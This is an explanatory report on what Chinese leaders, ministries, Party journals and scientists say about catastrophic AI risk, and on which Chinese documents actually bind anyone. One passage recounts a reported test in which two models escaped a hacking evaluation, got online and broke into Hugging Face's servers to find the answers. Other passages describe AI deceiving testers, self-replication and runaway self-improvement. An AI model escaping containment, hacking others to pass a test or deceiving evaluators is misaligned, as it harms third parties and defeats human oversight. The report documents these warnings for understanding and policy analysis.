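# What Chinese Scientists and Officials Say About AI Risk, and What Their Institutions Do About It

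## Who speaks for China on AI risk, and with what authority?

China and the United States are the two main developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Scientists and officials in both countries have warned that such models could do harm on a very large scale. In China, a one-party state, the president, an internet regulator, a university dean and a tabloid newspaper may use almost the same words to give these warnings, but few of those speakers can make anyone act on the warnings.

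Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass harm. One form is misuse, such as using a model to make a biological or chemical weapon or to break into the computers that run a power grid. The other is loss of control (失控, *shikong*), in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Researchers often connect loss of control with recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same.

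In a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, described a technical document from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee. The committee advised AI providers to watch for deception, self-replication and self-modification by their models, and for misuse in cyber, biological and chemical attacks, but it included no concrete tests for any of these.

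### What *anquan* means

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so English translations of it vary. When President Xi Jinping opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, he asked how *anquan* could be maintained once algorithms take part in decisions. The official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), uses "security" there, while the newsletter Sinocism's translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), uses "safety". Elsewhere in the speech, the official translators wrote both words. TC260's translators also used both in the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, with "safety" in the title and "security" in the principles.

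*Anquan* also covers the stability of the regime. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes how China's first AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations. These were meant to stop politically sensitive content and content that infringed citizens' economic or social rights, so a model that explained how to culture a pathogen could still pass.

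Critics conclude that the political meaning of "safety" is the one that counts. The China Media Project (2025) pointed to a set of AI standards from China's internet regulator and argued that parts of the official idea of safety would be considered unsafe in freer societies. *'AI safety' also means protection from authoritarian abuse*, published by Open Forum, went further and argued that the Chinese government has adopted a definition that puts regime security above human wellbeing.

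That reading fits the early regulations well but the Party's July 2024 plenum decision poorly. The decision called for an AI *anquan* oversight system in a passage on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. As Sheehan noted, it dealt with AI-generated content only briefly, in a separate section. One analyst told the China Media Project that this was the first time such a senior document had directly referred to AI safety as a matter of public safety rather than content. The context usually makes clear whether an author means "safety" or "security" by *anquan*, and where it doesn't, Sheehan writes "safety/security".

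"Controllable" (可控, *kekong*) is also ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology among its possible meanings. *Shikong*, or loss of control, is narrower, which is why analysts took notice when Xi used it about AI.

### The speakers, from the top down

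The Communist Party stands above the state. In 2017 it added to its charter the line that "the Party leads everything", including the government, the military and the schools (Jamestown Foundation, 2025). According to Sheehan's mid-2026 guide to the bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the Party exercises real power through its commissions and through its committees inside state organisations.

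Xi, the Party's general secretary and China's president, speaks with the most authority. He leads the Politburo and its seven-member Standing Committee. Of the committee's other members, Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang matter most for AI. Cai, who is Xi's chief of staff, chairs the Party commission for cyberspace, and Ding chairs the one for science and technology. The public learns what the Politburo thinks about AI mainly from summaries of its closed study sessions.

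The State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, comes next. It issued the national AI plan of 2017 and the "AI+" plan of 2025, which aims to spread AI through the economy. AFP's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026) reports that Li warned a World Economic Forum meeting in June 2026 of "losing control of technology", a warning that carries weight because he is the country's number-two leader.

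The ministries divide the subject among themselves:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of AI services. It doubles as the office of Cai's commission, and its head is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, has coordinated AI policy across ministries since 2023. The leadership never announced this role, and Sheehan could not establish how it works.
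- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes and partly regulates the AI industry.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and advises the leadership on where the technology is going.
- The Ministry of State Security, the intelligence service, has a hand in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. Its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).
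- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China in international talks on AI.

Foreigners hear the Foreign Ministry most and should probably weigh it least. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing, judges that the ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the bodies that run AI at home. The briefing's authors find an "expertise-authority gap" across the whole system: the people who can test a model cannot order anything, and the people who can give orders cannot test a model. (They find the same gap in Washington.)

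TC260 sits below the ministries, under the CAC. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes its safety framework as an account of how technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks, which is not the same as a statement by the leadership. State think tanks and laboratories stand at about the same level. They include MIIT's research academy CAICT, as well as the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, both of which the 2024 survey *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists as government-backed research institutions. Several of these bodies belong to CnAISDA, a network that its founders present abroad as China's counterpart to AI safety institutes.

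Senior academics carry more weight than their formal position suggests. In the United States, company executives dominate the argument over AI policy. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate, and that the government fills its advisory bodies with professors. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 study of CnAISDA singled out three such figures: Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, by the blogger logogram, collects scientists' warnings, most of them in Chinese and many from speeches to wholly Chinese audiences with no English publicity. The selection is one blogger's, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the scientists are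 mostly trying to reassure foreigners.

Companies prefer to lobby in private. In 2023 the search company Baidu lobbied quietly against a strict draft rule on generative AI, while scholars criticized the rule in print.

Foreign reporters quote state media most freely, but these outlets differ in authority. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) sets out a ranking from the China analysts Alice Miller and Michael Swaine. An editorial in the *People's Daily* is highly authoritative, because the paper represents the Party's Central Committee. Commentaries under house pen names such as "Zhong Sheng" rank lower, and Swaine later reclassified them as prominent but non-authoritative. A signed essay by a scholar or Party member ranks lower again. The *Global Times*, a commercial tabloid that the *People's Daily* owns, has no authority in this sense. In September 2026 it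 attacked the American developer Anthropic's calls to slow AI down as a "Cold War" tactic. The attack suggests that the authorities allow this view in print, but it is only weak evidence that they share it.

Foreign leaders are no better as a source on China's position. Before Xi's visit to Washington that month, President Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. At the White House, Xi then called for AI to stay "always under human control", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

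### Which documents bind anyone

China Justice Observer ranks Chinese law in four levels, from highest to lowest force: the constitution, laws, administrative regulations of the State Council, and departmental rules together with local legislation. China Daily's English text of the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) shows the same types. The list does not include plans, opinions, frameworks, speeches or Party decisions, although a ministry takes a risk if it ignores a Party decision.

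| Document | Issued by | Example on AI | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decision | Central Committee | Call for an AI safety oversight system, July 2024 | Officials, politically; no company directly |
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | No general AI law so far | Everyone |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Rarely used for AI | Everyone it covers |
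| Departmental rule | CAC with other ministries | Generative AI measures, July 2023 | Companies that offer the service |
| Plan or opinion | State Council or ministries | AI+ plan, 2025; opinions on AI agents, May 2026 | Lower offices; for companies, notice of what is coming |
| Technical standard | TC260 and industry bodies | Security requirements for generative AI, 2024 | Voluntary on paper |
| Framework | TC260 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Nobody |
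| Speech, editorial or essay | Leaders, newspapers, scholars | Xi at WAIC, July 2026 | Nobody in law |

The documents with the most political weight tend to have the least legal force. Ng places the Party decision among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks, but it sets no requirements for companies. Company lawyers look instead to the departmental rule, which is binding even though it ranks lowest among China's forms of law. Almost all of the country's binding AI rules are at that level, and in August 2026 a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting only that China was "accelerating research" into broader legislation.

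TC260's technical document is voluntary, but it affects how companies meet a mandatory requirement. The 2023 measures require developers to assess the safety of their own models before registering their generative AI services, and Ng explained that these self-assessments largely follow the document. A company that doesn't follow it must satisfy the regulator some other way.

The order in which agencies sign a joint rule is one measure of their bureaucratic influence, which is tied to budgets and careers, according to the Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy (2025). The CAC signed the 2023 measures first and the NDRC second, ahead of five other bodies.

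### Control and adoption

That second signature marked a shift between two camps. The CAC, the police ministry and the Ministry of State Security mainly pursue control, while the NDRC, MIIT and the Ministry of Science and Technology mainly pursue rapid development and adoption. In April 2023 the CAC had proposed that developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Scholars and companies objected, the economy was weak, ChatGPT had just shown how far behind China was, and the final text was much softer. The Carnegie history finds a cycle in such episodes, in which leaders favour growth when they feel technologically behind and turn to control when they feel strong.

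The camps are useful as a first guess, but there are many exceptions. Although the CAC belongs to the camp more inclined to restrain AI, it registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before. MIIT, from the growth camp, led the 2025 regulation that requires ethics reviews in sensitive fields of science. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued opinions on AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The consultancy Trivium China, in *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026), called the result a familiar dual-track approach that speeds up development and tightens security together. Advocates of growth also appeal to *anquan*, often quoting a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to it.

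A regulator can control AI without being concerned about catastrophe. The CAC spent most of its years as an AI regulator focused on political content. Sheehan says its interest widened to include AI-enabled cyberattacks, agents and extreme risks in roughly the last two years.

### One warning from a professor, a think tank and Xi

Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University and the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper in 2021 on machines that match human abilities in all areas. He and his coauthors wrote that such a system might improve itself until it far surpassed human thinking, and that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". The paper was not binding, but it mattered because Gao sits on high-level state advisory bodies and has led a Politburo study session on AI. He was also free to change his emphasis, and at the World AI Conference (WAIC)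 in 2024 he described such machines as a distant possibility.

*Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, from the think tank Fudan Development Institute, warns that risks "could spiral out of control" if innovation outpaces governance. It proposes oversight at every stage, from design to emergency response, under a slogan about advancing development and security with "two hands, both strong". Officials could copy this directly into a draft policy, but it is harder to show that they do. In July 2024, the Shanghai AI Lab and a group of policy advisers urged governments to treat the results of AI safety research as global public goods. Nine months later, the Politburo called AI a "global public good" in its summary of a study session, a first for the Chinese government according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. The Politburo may have adopted the phrase from the earlier proposal,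 but it applied it to AI as a whole rather than to safety research.

At WAIC in July 2026, Xi said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati believes it was his first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. The speech didn't change any rules, but it strengthened the position of every official who wanted to write one. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Arcesati, more cautious, did not think the speech showed that China's leaders worry about AI systems with aims of their own, as safety researchers abroad do. She thought tighter control of the industry was as possible as more safety research.

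The text itself gives some reason for caution. Xi called for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. The Politburo's summary had contained nearly the same list in April 2025, and fifteen months later Xi was still saying that governments "should put in place" such systems. The warning will affect Chinese developers when the CAC and its co-signatories write it into a rule, or when the CAC adds a question to the self-assessment that developers already complete. Ng pointed out in 2024 that the CAC could ask about biological weapons this way, using a registry it already runs.

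## What have China's leaders and ministries said about catastrophic risk?

China's leaders have promised for almost a decade to keep AI under control, but until recently they did not describe what losing control would look like. In its 2017 national AI plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, the State Council called for development that was "safe, reliable and controllable". Xi used the same phrase in April 2025 and again in July 2026. Because "controllable" can mean many things, the phrase on its own is poor evidence that anyone in government was thinking about catastrophe.

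A Chinese diplomat talked about AI that people might be unable to stop three years before Xi did. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that the world had to keep AI from "turning into a runaway wild horse" and to preserve "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". The quotations come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American research and advocacy group. MIRI picked them to show that China wants to coordinate on AI, so they are not a balanced sample. Zhang also spoke about autonomous killing by machines, so he may have had weapons in mind as much as runaway software.

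### From the plenum to the Politburo

The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 called for an AI safety oversight system. It was addressed to the Party's own officials, and the Central Committee did not explain what the overseers should look for. One early interpretation came from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security services. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), an official of the think tank's national security research centre predicted in an essay that AI safety would be a "key area of work for the next five years". The essay recommended preventing misuse of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. It also listed China developing AI more slowly than other countries as a national security risk.

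Ding Xuexiang, the Standing Committee member in charge of science and technology, told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", a term for a threat that is highly probable but neglected. He promised that China would not take part in such a competition. Ding also praised the UN's record in governing nuclear and biological technology and wanted it to play a similar role for AI.

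Concordia AI found no earlier case of a Chinese official using "gray rhino" about international AI competition. Senior officials rarely apply the label to a specific risk, and when they applied it to finance, government action tended to accompany it, which is a reason to take the phrase seriously. But Ding was describing the danger of governments racing each other, and he said nothing comparable about what AI systems themselves might do. American export controls had also left China with less access to advanced chips, so it gave up little by asking everyone not to race.

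A month later the government released a new National Emergency Response Plan, replacing a version from 2005. The plan lists AI safety among the risks that officials must monitor, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days after its release, Xi led a Politburo study session on "constructing a safer China" that grouped AI with natural disasters, industrial accidents, and food and drug safety. The Politburo wanted "preemptive prevention" in all these fields. This language attracted less attention abroad than the gray rhino, but it may matter more, because it gives officials a reason to include AI in their existing plans and budgets for deadly hazards.

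On April 25, 2025, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi told the 24-member body that AI brought "unprecedented development opportunities" and "unprecedented risks and challenges". Concordia AI reports that no Chinese government text had used the second phrase about AI before. It also considers the accompanying call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response one of the most specific passages on AI safety in any high-level document up to then.

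Xi's remarks were only relatively specific. The published summary mentions neither generative AI nor artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match people across most mental tasks. Much of his speech was about chips, basic software, computing power, tax incentives and training more engineers. Four days later he visited a Shanghai start-up centre that specialises in large models. The success of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models had impressed the world that winter, may have prompted the session more than fear did.

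The choice of lecturer is also ambiguous evidence. Zheng Nanning, an engineer known for computer vision, had rarely discussed large models in public. However, Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that in July he told the World AI Conference that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He may have told the Politburo the same thing in April, but its summary includes nothing similar.

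### Li and Xi name the danger

Premier Li Qiang opened that conference in July 2025 before an audience of Chinese and foreign officials, scientists and executives. He acknowledged that the "risks and challenges brought by AI are drawing widespread attention" and said that humans should always control the technology. Concordia AI, whose staff attended, found the official summary similar to his speech a year earlier. The government never published Li's full remarks, which covered some of these subjects in more depth. Public summaries may therefore understate what Chinese leaders say about risk, at least to a friendly audience.

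The ministers at the same conference focused more on inequality between countries than on safety. At a meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations, science minister Yin Hejun named technological monopolies and the gap between rich and poor countries as the major challenges of AI. Vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu also concentrated on that gap. The clearest remarks on safety came from a less senior official, Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre at the NDRC. He called for countries to work together on safety research, standards and policy for frontier AI.

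Li went further at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian in June 2026. According to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, he said that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments put off regulation. He also mentioned job disruption, security threats and ethical lapses. Of the statements covered here, this is the first in which a member of the Standing Committee named loss of control as a possible outcome.

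Neither the OECD entry nor AFP's report is an official text, and their wording differs in an important way. AFP quoted Li as warning of "losing control of technology", which could mean either that AI resists its operators or that it spreads faster than governments can write rules for it. Li's remedy, faster regulation, fits the second meaning at least as well as the first.

On July 17, 2026, Xi addressed the World AI Conference for the first time. He opened with questions, including how people should get along with machines once machines begin to think. He then made four proposals, on openness and innovation, risk, exchange between civilisations, and global governance. The proposal on risk contained the call to "forestall loss of control" and a demand that governments "ensure that AI is always under human control", in the translation MIRI quotes.

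At the UN, Zhang had compared AI to a wild horse that needed a stop button. Xi instead compared it to a *qianlima* (千里马), a legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li* in a day, and asked for it to run "both fast and steadily".

### How the Party press handled loss of control

Party writers disagreed about this. In June, *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a journal on the website of the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth"), had asked three scholars what people need as AI grows stronger. One contributor, Yang Jianlei (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, described panic about machines replacing humans as a "fog" caused by ignorance of the technology, and said it could lead to strategic misjudgements. Yang argued that AI has no independent consciousness and remains a tool of production in the Marxist sense.

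Two days after Xi's speech, *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary on the horse metaphor, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* ("Make AI, This Thousand-Li Horse, Run Both Fast and Steadily," 2026). It cited biased algorithms, feeds that trap people in a single point of view, and the misuse of personal data as reasons for running steadily, but left out the one new danger Xi had named.

Five days later the same website published a much more alarmed essay, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Will Take the Blame if AI Escapes Control?", 2026). Zhong opens by saying that something people had long feared has finally happened. The American company OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a test of their hacking ability. The testers had relaxed the models' safety restrictions to see how much they could do, but had not given them direct access to the internet. The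 models found a flaw in the barrier, got online, identified the model-sharing platform Hugging Face as a possible source of material about the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong compared them to a student who escapes from the exam hall to search the teacher's desk for the answers.

Zhong explained that the models had no malice and were removing obstacles to a task. This explanation would be familiar to Western safety researchers, and it resembles the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips because its only goal is to make them. Zhong also argued that even if everything an AI says is safe, the result of its actions may not be, because it can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a route its designers never imagined. That conclusion fits badly with the older Chinese approach to AI safety, which focused on content.

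Zhong quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, who puts the chance of complete loss of control at 10 to 20 percent. He also quoted Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong's view was closer to Hinton's, and he wrote that a growing number of people consider the risk real. The essay's title, however, blames the United States, whose market-led approach had, in Zhong's view, put too little emphasis on safety. Writers in the Party press can more easily describe AI escaping human control when the AI is American, and the essay reports no comparable test of a Chinese model.

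### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had already written about AI in *Qiushi* in April 2025, but only in one paragraph of a long essay on national security. He called AI's development "explosive", complained that advanced countries were trying to hold back the rest, and asked for technology that was "safe, reliable and controllable". Concordia AI took that phrase as a hint of concern about loss of control. That reading seems generous, because officials had long used the phrase about other subjects.

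On September 13, 2026, Chen published an essay devoted to the subject in a magazine run by the CAC. David Cowhig (2026) translated its opening in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. Before turning to risk, Chen summarised Xi's guidance under eight headings. The first is that AI is a strategic industry that the country must build into its overall development plans. The second is that innovation is the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement".

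Chen then set out six principal risks, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). Political stability comes first. Adversaries who abuse AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security", as translated in NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*. Chen was referring to deepfakes, invented political rumours and large numbers of automated accounts, which "hostile forces" could use for "cognitive warfare". In Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave the example of a forged video in which Xi appears to make an announcement he never made.

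Cyberthreats come second, according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*. Chen said that certain countries and organisations can now find many software flaws quickly, link them automatically into a route of attack and carry out complicated break-ins. He said this makes attacks on China's critical infrastructure far cheaper and easier. He named two American models as examples, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

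Press accounts of the essay describe three further dangers without making clear how Chen numbered them:

- Foreign intelligence agencies could use AI to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information on a large scale.
- Countries with a lead in AI could invoke national security to restrict technology exports, and could "monopolize" industry standards.
- Armies with better algorithms could see, judge and strike more accurately, and so take the initiative on the battlefield. Vanguardia's *El jefe de los servicios de inteligencia chinos advierte* quotes this passage.

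Thorbecke points out that Chen's essay does not mention human extinction. In every danger that she and the other reporters describe, a person or government uses AI against China. The essay is still partly about catastrophic risk, because an automated attack on a power grid could do mass harm even if people never lost control of the AI. Foreign reporters tended to miss this when they contrasted Chen's political worries with American fears for humanity.

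The order of the list is good evidence of the Ministry of State Security's priorities, but weaker evidence of the priorities of the leadership as a whole. The ministry's job is to catch spies and protect the Party's hold on power, so its minister could hardly have put anything else first. The emergency planners, who had a different job, listed AI beside animal epidemics.

The essay appeared eleven days before Xi met Trump in Washington. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told Infobae that it drew a red line before the talks. He said Beijing saw AI safety in terms of rivalry and would never trade political security for an international agreement. That may be right, but Chen was writing in a Chinese regulator's magazine and calling for domestic measures, including more Party control over AI and stricter state supervision. State media emphasized milder points for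 foreign readers. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) led with Chen's request for a system to prevent and control AI risks and the problem of technology outpacing the law.

### The "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

The strongest wording in the official record appeared in *Qiushi* on November 16, 2026, in Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). The article is about the practical difficulties of governing AI across borders, mostly slow negotiations, competing forums and unequal access to technology. The sentence that made it famous ends a paragraph on dangers that no country can contain alone, right after Qing Yuan describes forged recordings of politicians, AI-driven attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a conflict by mistake.

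The article describes it as "more alarming" that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. It says that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发, *zhineng baofa*), AI could develop goals that do not match human expectations, which might even create major risks "that threaten human survival".

The sentence has four parts: evidence from existing models, rapid growth in intelligence, goals that diverge from human ones, and possible extinction. Xi and Li had said that people might lose control, but not how, or what would happen next. Qing Yuan described both, and treated the first stage as already under way. A few lines earlier, the article describes advanced AI agents as showing continuous "self-evolution", with limits that established evaluation methods struggle to predict.

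Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that collected reactions to the article. Some Chinese readers were less struck by it. They read *zhineng baofa* more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", which could simply mean the current period of fast progress. On that reading, Qing Yuan was not necessarily predicting recursive self-improvement. The passage on self-evolution makes the stronger reading plausible, and the article refers to diverging goals and a threat to human survival however *baofa* is translated.

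It is harder to tell whether Qing Yuan speaks for the leadership. *Qiushi* is the Party's official journal of theory, and the article appeared in the printed magazine, not only on the website where Zhong Yan's essay ran. The article quotes Xi's July speech at length, presents its proposals as an application of that speech and ends by returning to his image of a horse. But the byline gives no office or title, unlike Chen Yixin's, and jacquesthibs notes that some may read the article as the journal's own view and not as a shift in policy. Signed articles also rank below editorials in Party publications.

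It seems safe to conclude only that the editors of the Party's leading theoretical journal considered an extinction warning compatible with Xi's position, not that anyone on the Standing Committee expects an intelligence explosion. That is still a change from June, when Yang could treat fear of AI as a misunderstanding to be cleared up.

The article's remedies are much less dramatic than its warning. Qing Yuan wanted countries to share tools for detecting risks, tracing software flaws and spotting deepfakes, and wanted governments to pass laws and set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the same measures Xi listed in his speech. Because rival powers could not agree on everything soon, Qing Yuan wanted them to begin with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there.

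Starting with easy subjects is a sensible way to build trust if there is plenty of time. But the same article says negotiating a single global technical standard can take years while AI advances by leaps, and it gives no estimate of when an intelligence explosion might come. It also blames unnamed countries' export controls and "small circles" for destroying the trust needed for joint risk assessment. The warning about human survival therefore also serves as an argument against American policy. It could still be sincere, since anyone who believed it would have good reason to want the two countries to cooperate.

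### Development first

None of these speakers concluded that China should develop AI more slowly. Ding told his Davos audience that a driver who cannot rely on the brakes cannot press the accelerator with confidence, implying that safety allows faster development. *Qiushi*'s commentary on the horse similarly said that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is reckless. Zhong Yan described an AI that had broken out of its test and attacked another company, but wrote that the answer was "by no means" to refuse to develop or use the technology. Chen thought China had to pursue its AI ambitions safely, or it might lose the technological race to the United States.

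The economic documents show the same order of priorities. In March 2025, after the gray rhino speech and the new emergency plan, the government's annual work report added large models and robots to its plans for AI but did not discuss AI safety. The NDRC's report did mention "integrating safety and ethics into AI R&D" for the first time, but the commission also announced a new venture fund for emerging technologies, including AI.

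Chinese officials tend to describe loss of control as a failure of government, which is one reason the warnings have not turned into calls for restraint. According to Li, it happens when regulation comes too late. Xi wanted to prevent it with laws, monitoring and emergency systems, and Qing Yuan hoped that better technical tools would let regulators catch up. According to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, the prevailing view among Chinese policymakers is that AI is a "powerful but governable technology". Someone who holds that view can take a warning about extinction seriously and respond with more regulation rather than less AI. Rao reported that Beijing dismissed American executives' calls in September 2026 for a slower pace.

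The two texts with the strongest warnings come closest to calling for a limit on development. Zhong asked leading companies to proceed with caution and fit their models with the necessary guardrails. Qing Yuan asked governments to draw safety red lines that nobody may cross and, in the same sentence, to leave industry enough room to experiment, but did not propose any specific red lines.

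## What do Chinese scientists and laboratory heads say, and where do they disagree?

In 2015, Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, wrote that he saw no fundamental barrier to building a machine that could surpass people, which he called a "superbrain". He argued that engineers could copy the workings of the human brain, that data would accumulate, that electronic parts were better than neurons, and that machines could work without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. Huang hoped that a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity, but he admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen".

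logogram, who translated these remarks, also records what the American defence analyst Thomas Mahnken told Congress in 2025. Mahnken suspected that there was "no parallel conversation" about AI risk in China. There was one, and it was at least ten years old. The people in it disagree about how soon the danger will arrive and what would cause it, and by late 2026 they were also arguing with American executives about whether anyone should slow down.

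### Warnings of extinction

Zeng Yi, who directs a centre for AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, speaks more bluntly than most. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. His long-term concern was that people have not "given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and he said that finding such reasons might take decades.

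In March 2024 Zeng said that a superintelligence would see people the way people see ants. Two years later, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said that scientists had no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out a catastrophe. MIRI quotes Zeng more often than any other scientist in its memo on Chinese attitudes, so foreign readers may overestimate how common his views are.

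Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, warned in June 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people", and he asked for more attention to "existential risks". Deception would be a serious problem for regulators, because most proposals for controlling AI rely on testing. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the testers learn little about what it will do afterwards.

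Zheng Nanning, the engineer who lectured the Politburo, worries about AI that runs its own training. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu and founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng signed it too, and that March he had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on their largest models for six months.

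Some policy scholars use similar language for a different purpose. In an April 2025 article, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy treated the danger mainly as a reason for diplomacy, writing that China and the United States should rebuild trust to "address the existential risks of AI".

### Spears and shields

Huang signed the pause letter too, but his later remarks are hard to reconcile with it. Asked in a 2025 interview whether advancing AI and making it safe were contradictory aims, he answered that nobody should blunt a spear for fear it is too sharp, and that people should build stronger shields instead. (The Chinese word for "contradiction" literally means "spear-shield".) Yet he gave no sign that he had changed his mind about the pause. He credited the letter with delaying OpenAI's GPT-5, which logogram finds implausible because OpenAI released several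 other major models in the meantime.

He has also called for people to invest as much in responding to risk as in development, though he doubts they will. His laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has not been a major producer of safety research. Huang distinguishes between sudden dangers, such as the first atomic bomb, which alarm everyone at once, and gradual ones, such as pollution from chemical fertilisers, which are hard to measure. He considers the flood of low-quality text from language models a gradual danger.

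Huang's most technical early statement of his concerns is the 2021 paper he wrote with Gao Wen and five other researchers, in which they called a catastrophe the default result. They traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". Western researchers had already drawn up similar lists. The solutions they propose are much weaker than their account of the risks. They suggest giving machines human values through evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs by repeated variation and selection, but in the next paragraph they judge that this would be extremely difficult and that only a complete simulation of the brain could do it. The passage does not read like a research plan, and logogram compares it to a ramble.

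Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab, proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a line plotting one against the other rises at 45 degrees. Taken literally, the law would require developers to hold back a model whenever safety research fell behind, which is close to what advocates of a slowdown want. But safety and capability have no common unit, so nobody can measure the current angle. Zhou mostly uses the law to argue that safety research gets too little effort.

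Zhou's laboratory published the idea with a three-step plan for trustworthy AI:

- In the first step, developers use basic training methods to make a model behave approximately as people want.
- In the second, they add tools for inspecting the model and intervening in what it does.
- In the third, the model reflects on its own actions and keeps refining its understanding of human values.

According to the plan, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had already partly reached the third step. logogram points out that some items in the plan, such as understanding a model's inner workings, are research goals rather than methods anyone can apply today. More recently, Zhou has said that developers should move from making AI safe to making "safe AI", with safety built in from the start. His example, the model SafeWork-R1, seems to have had fairly standard training. Still, his laboratory does some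 of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous abilities, and logogram thinks that, of these scientists, he has most clearly backed his words with resources.

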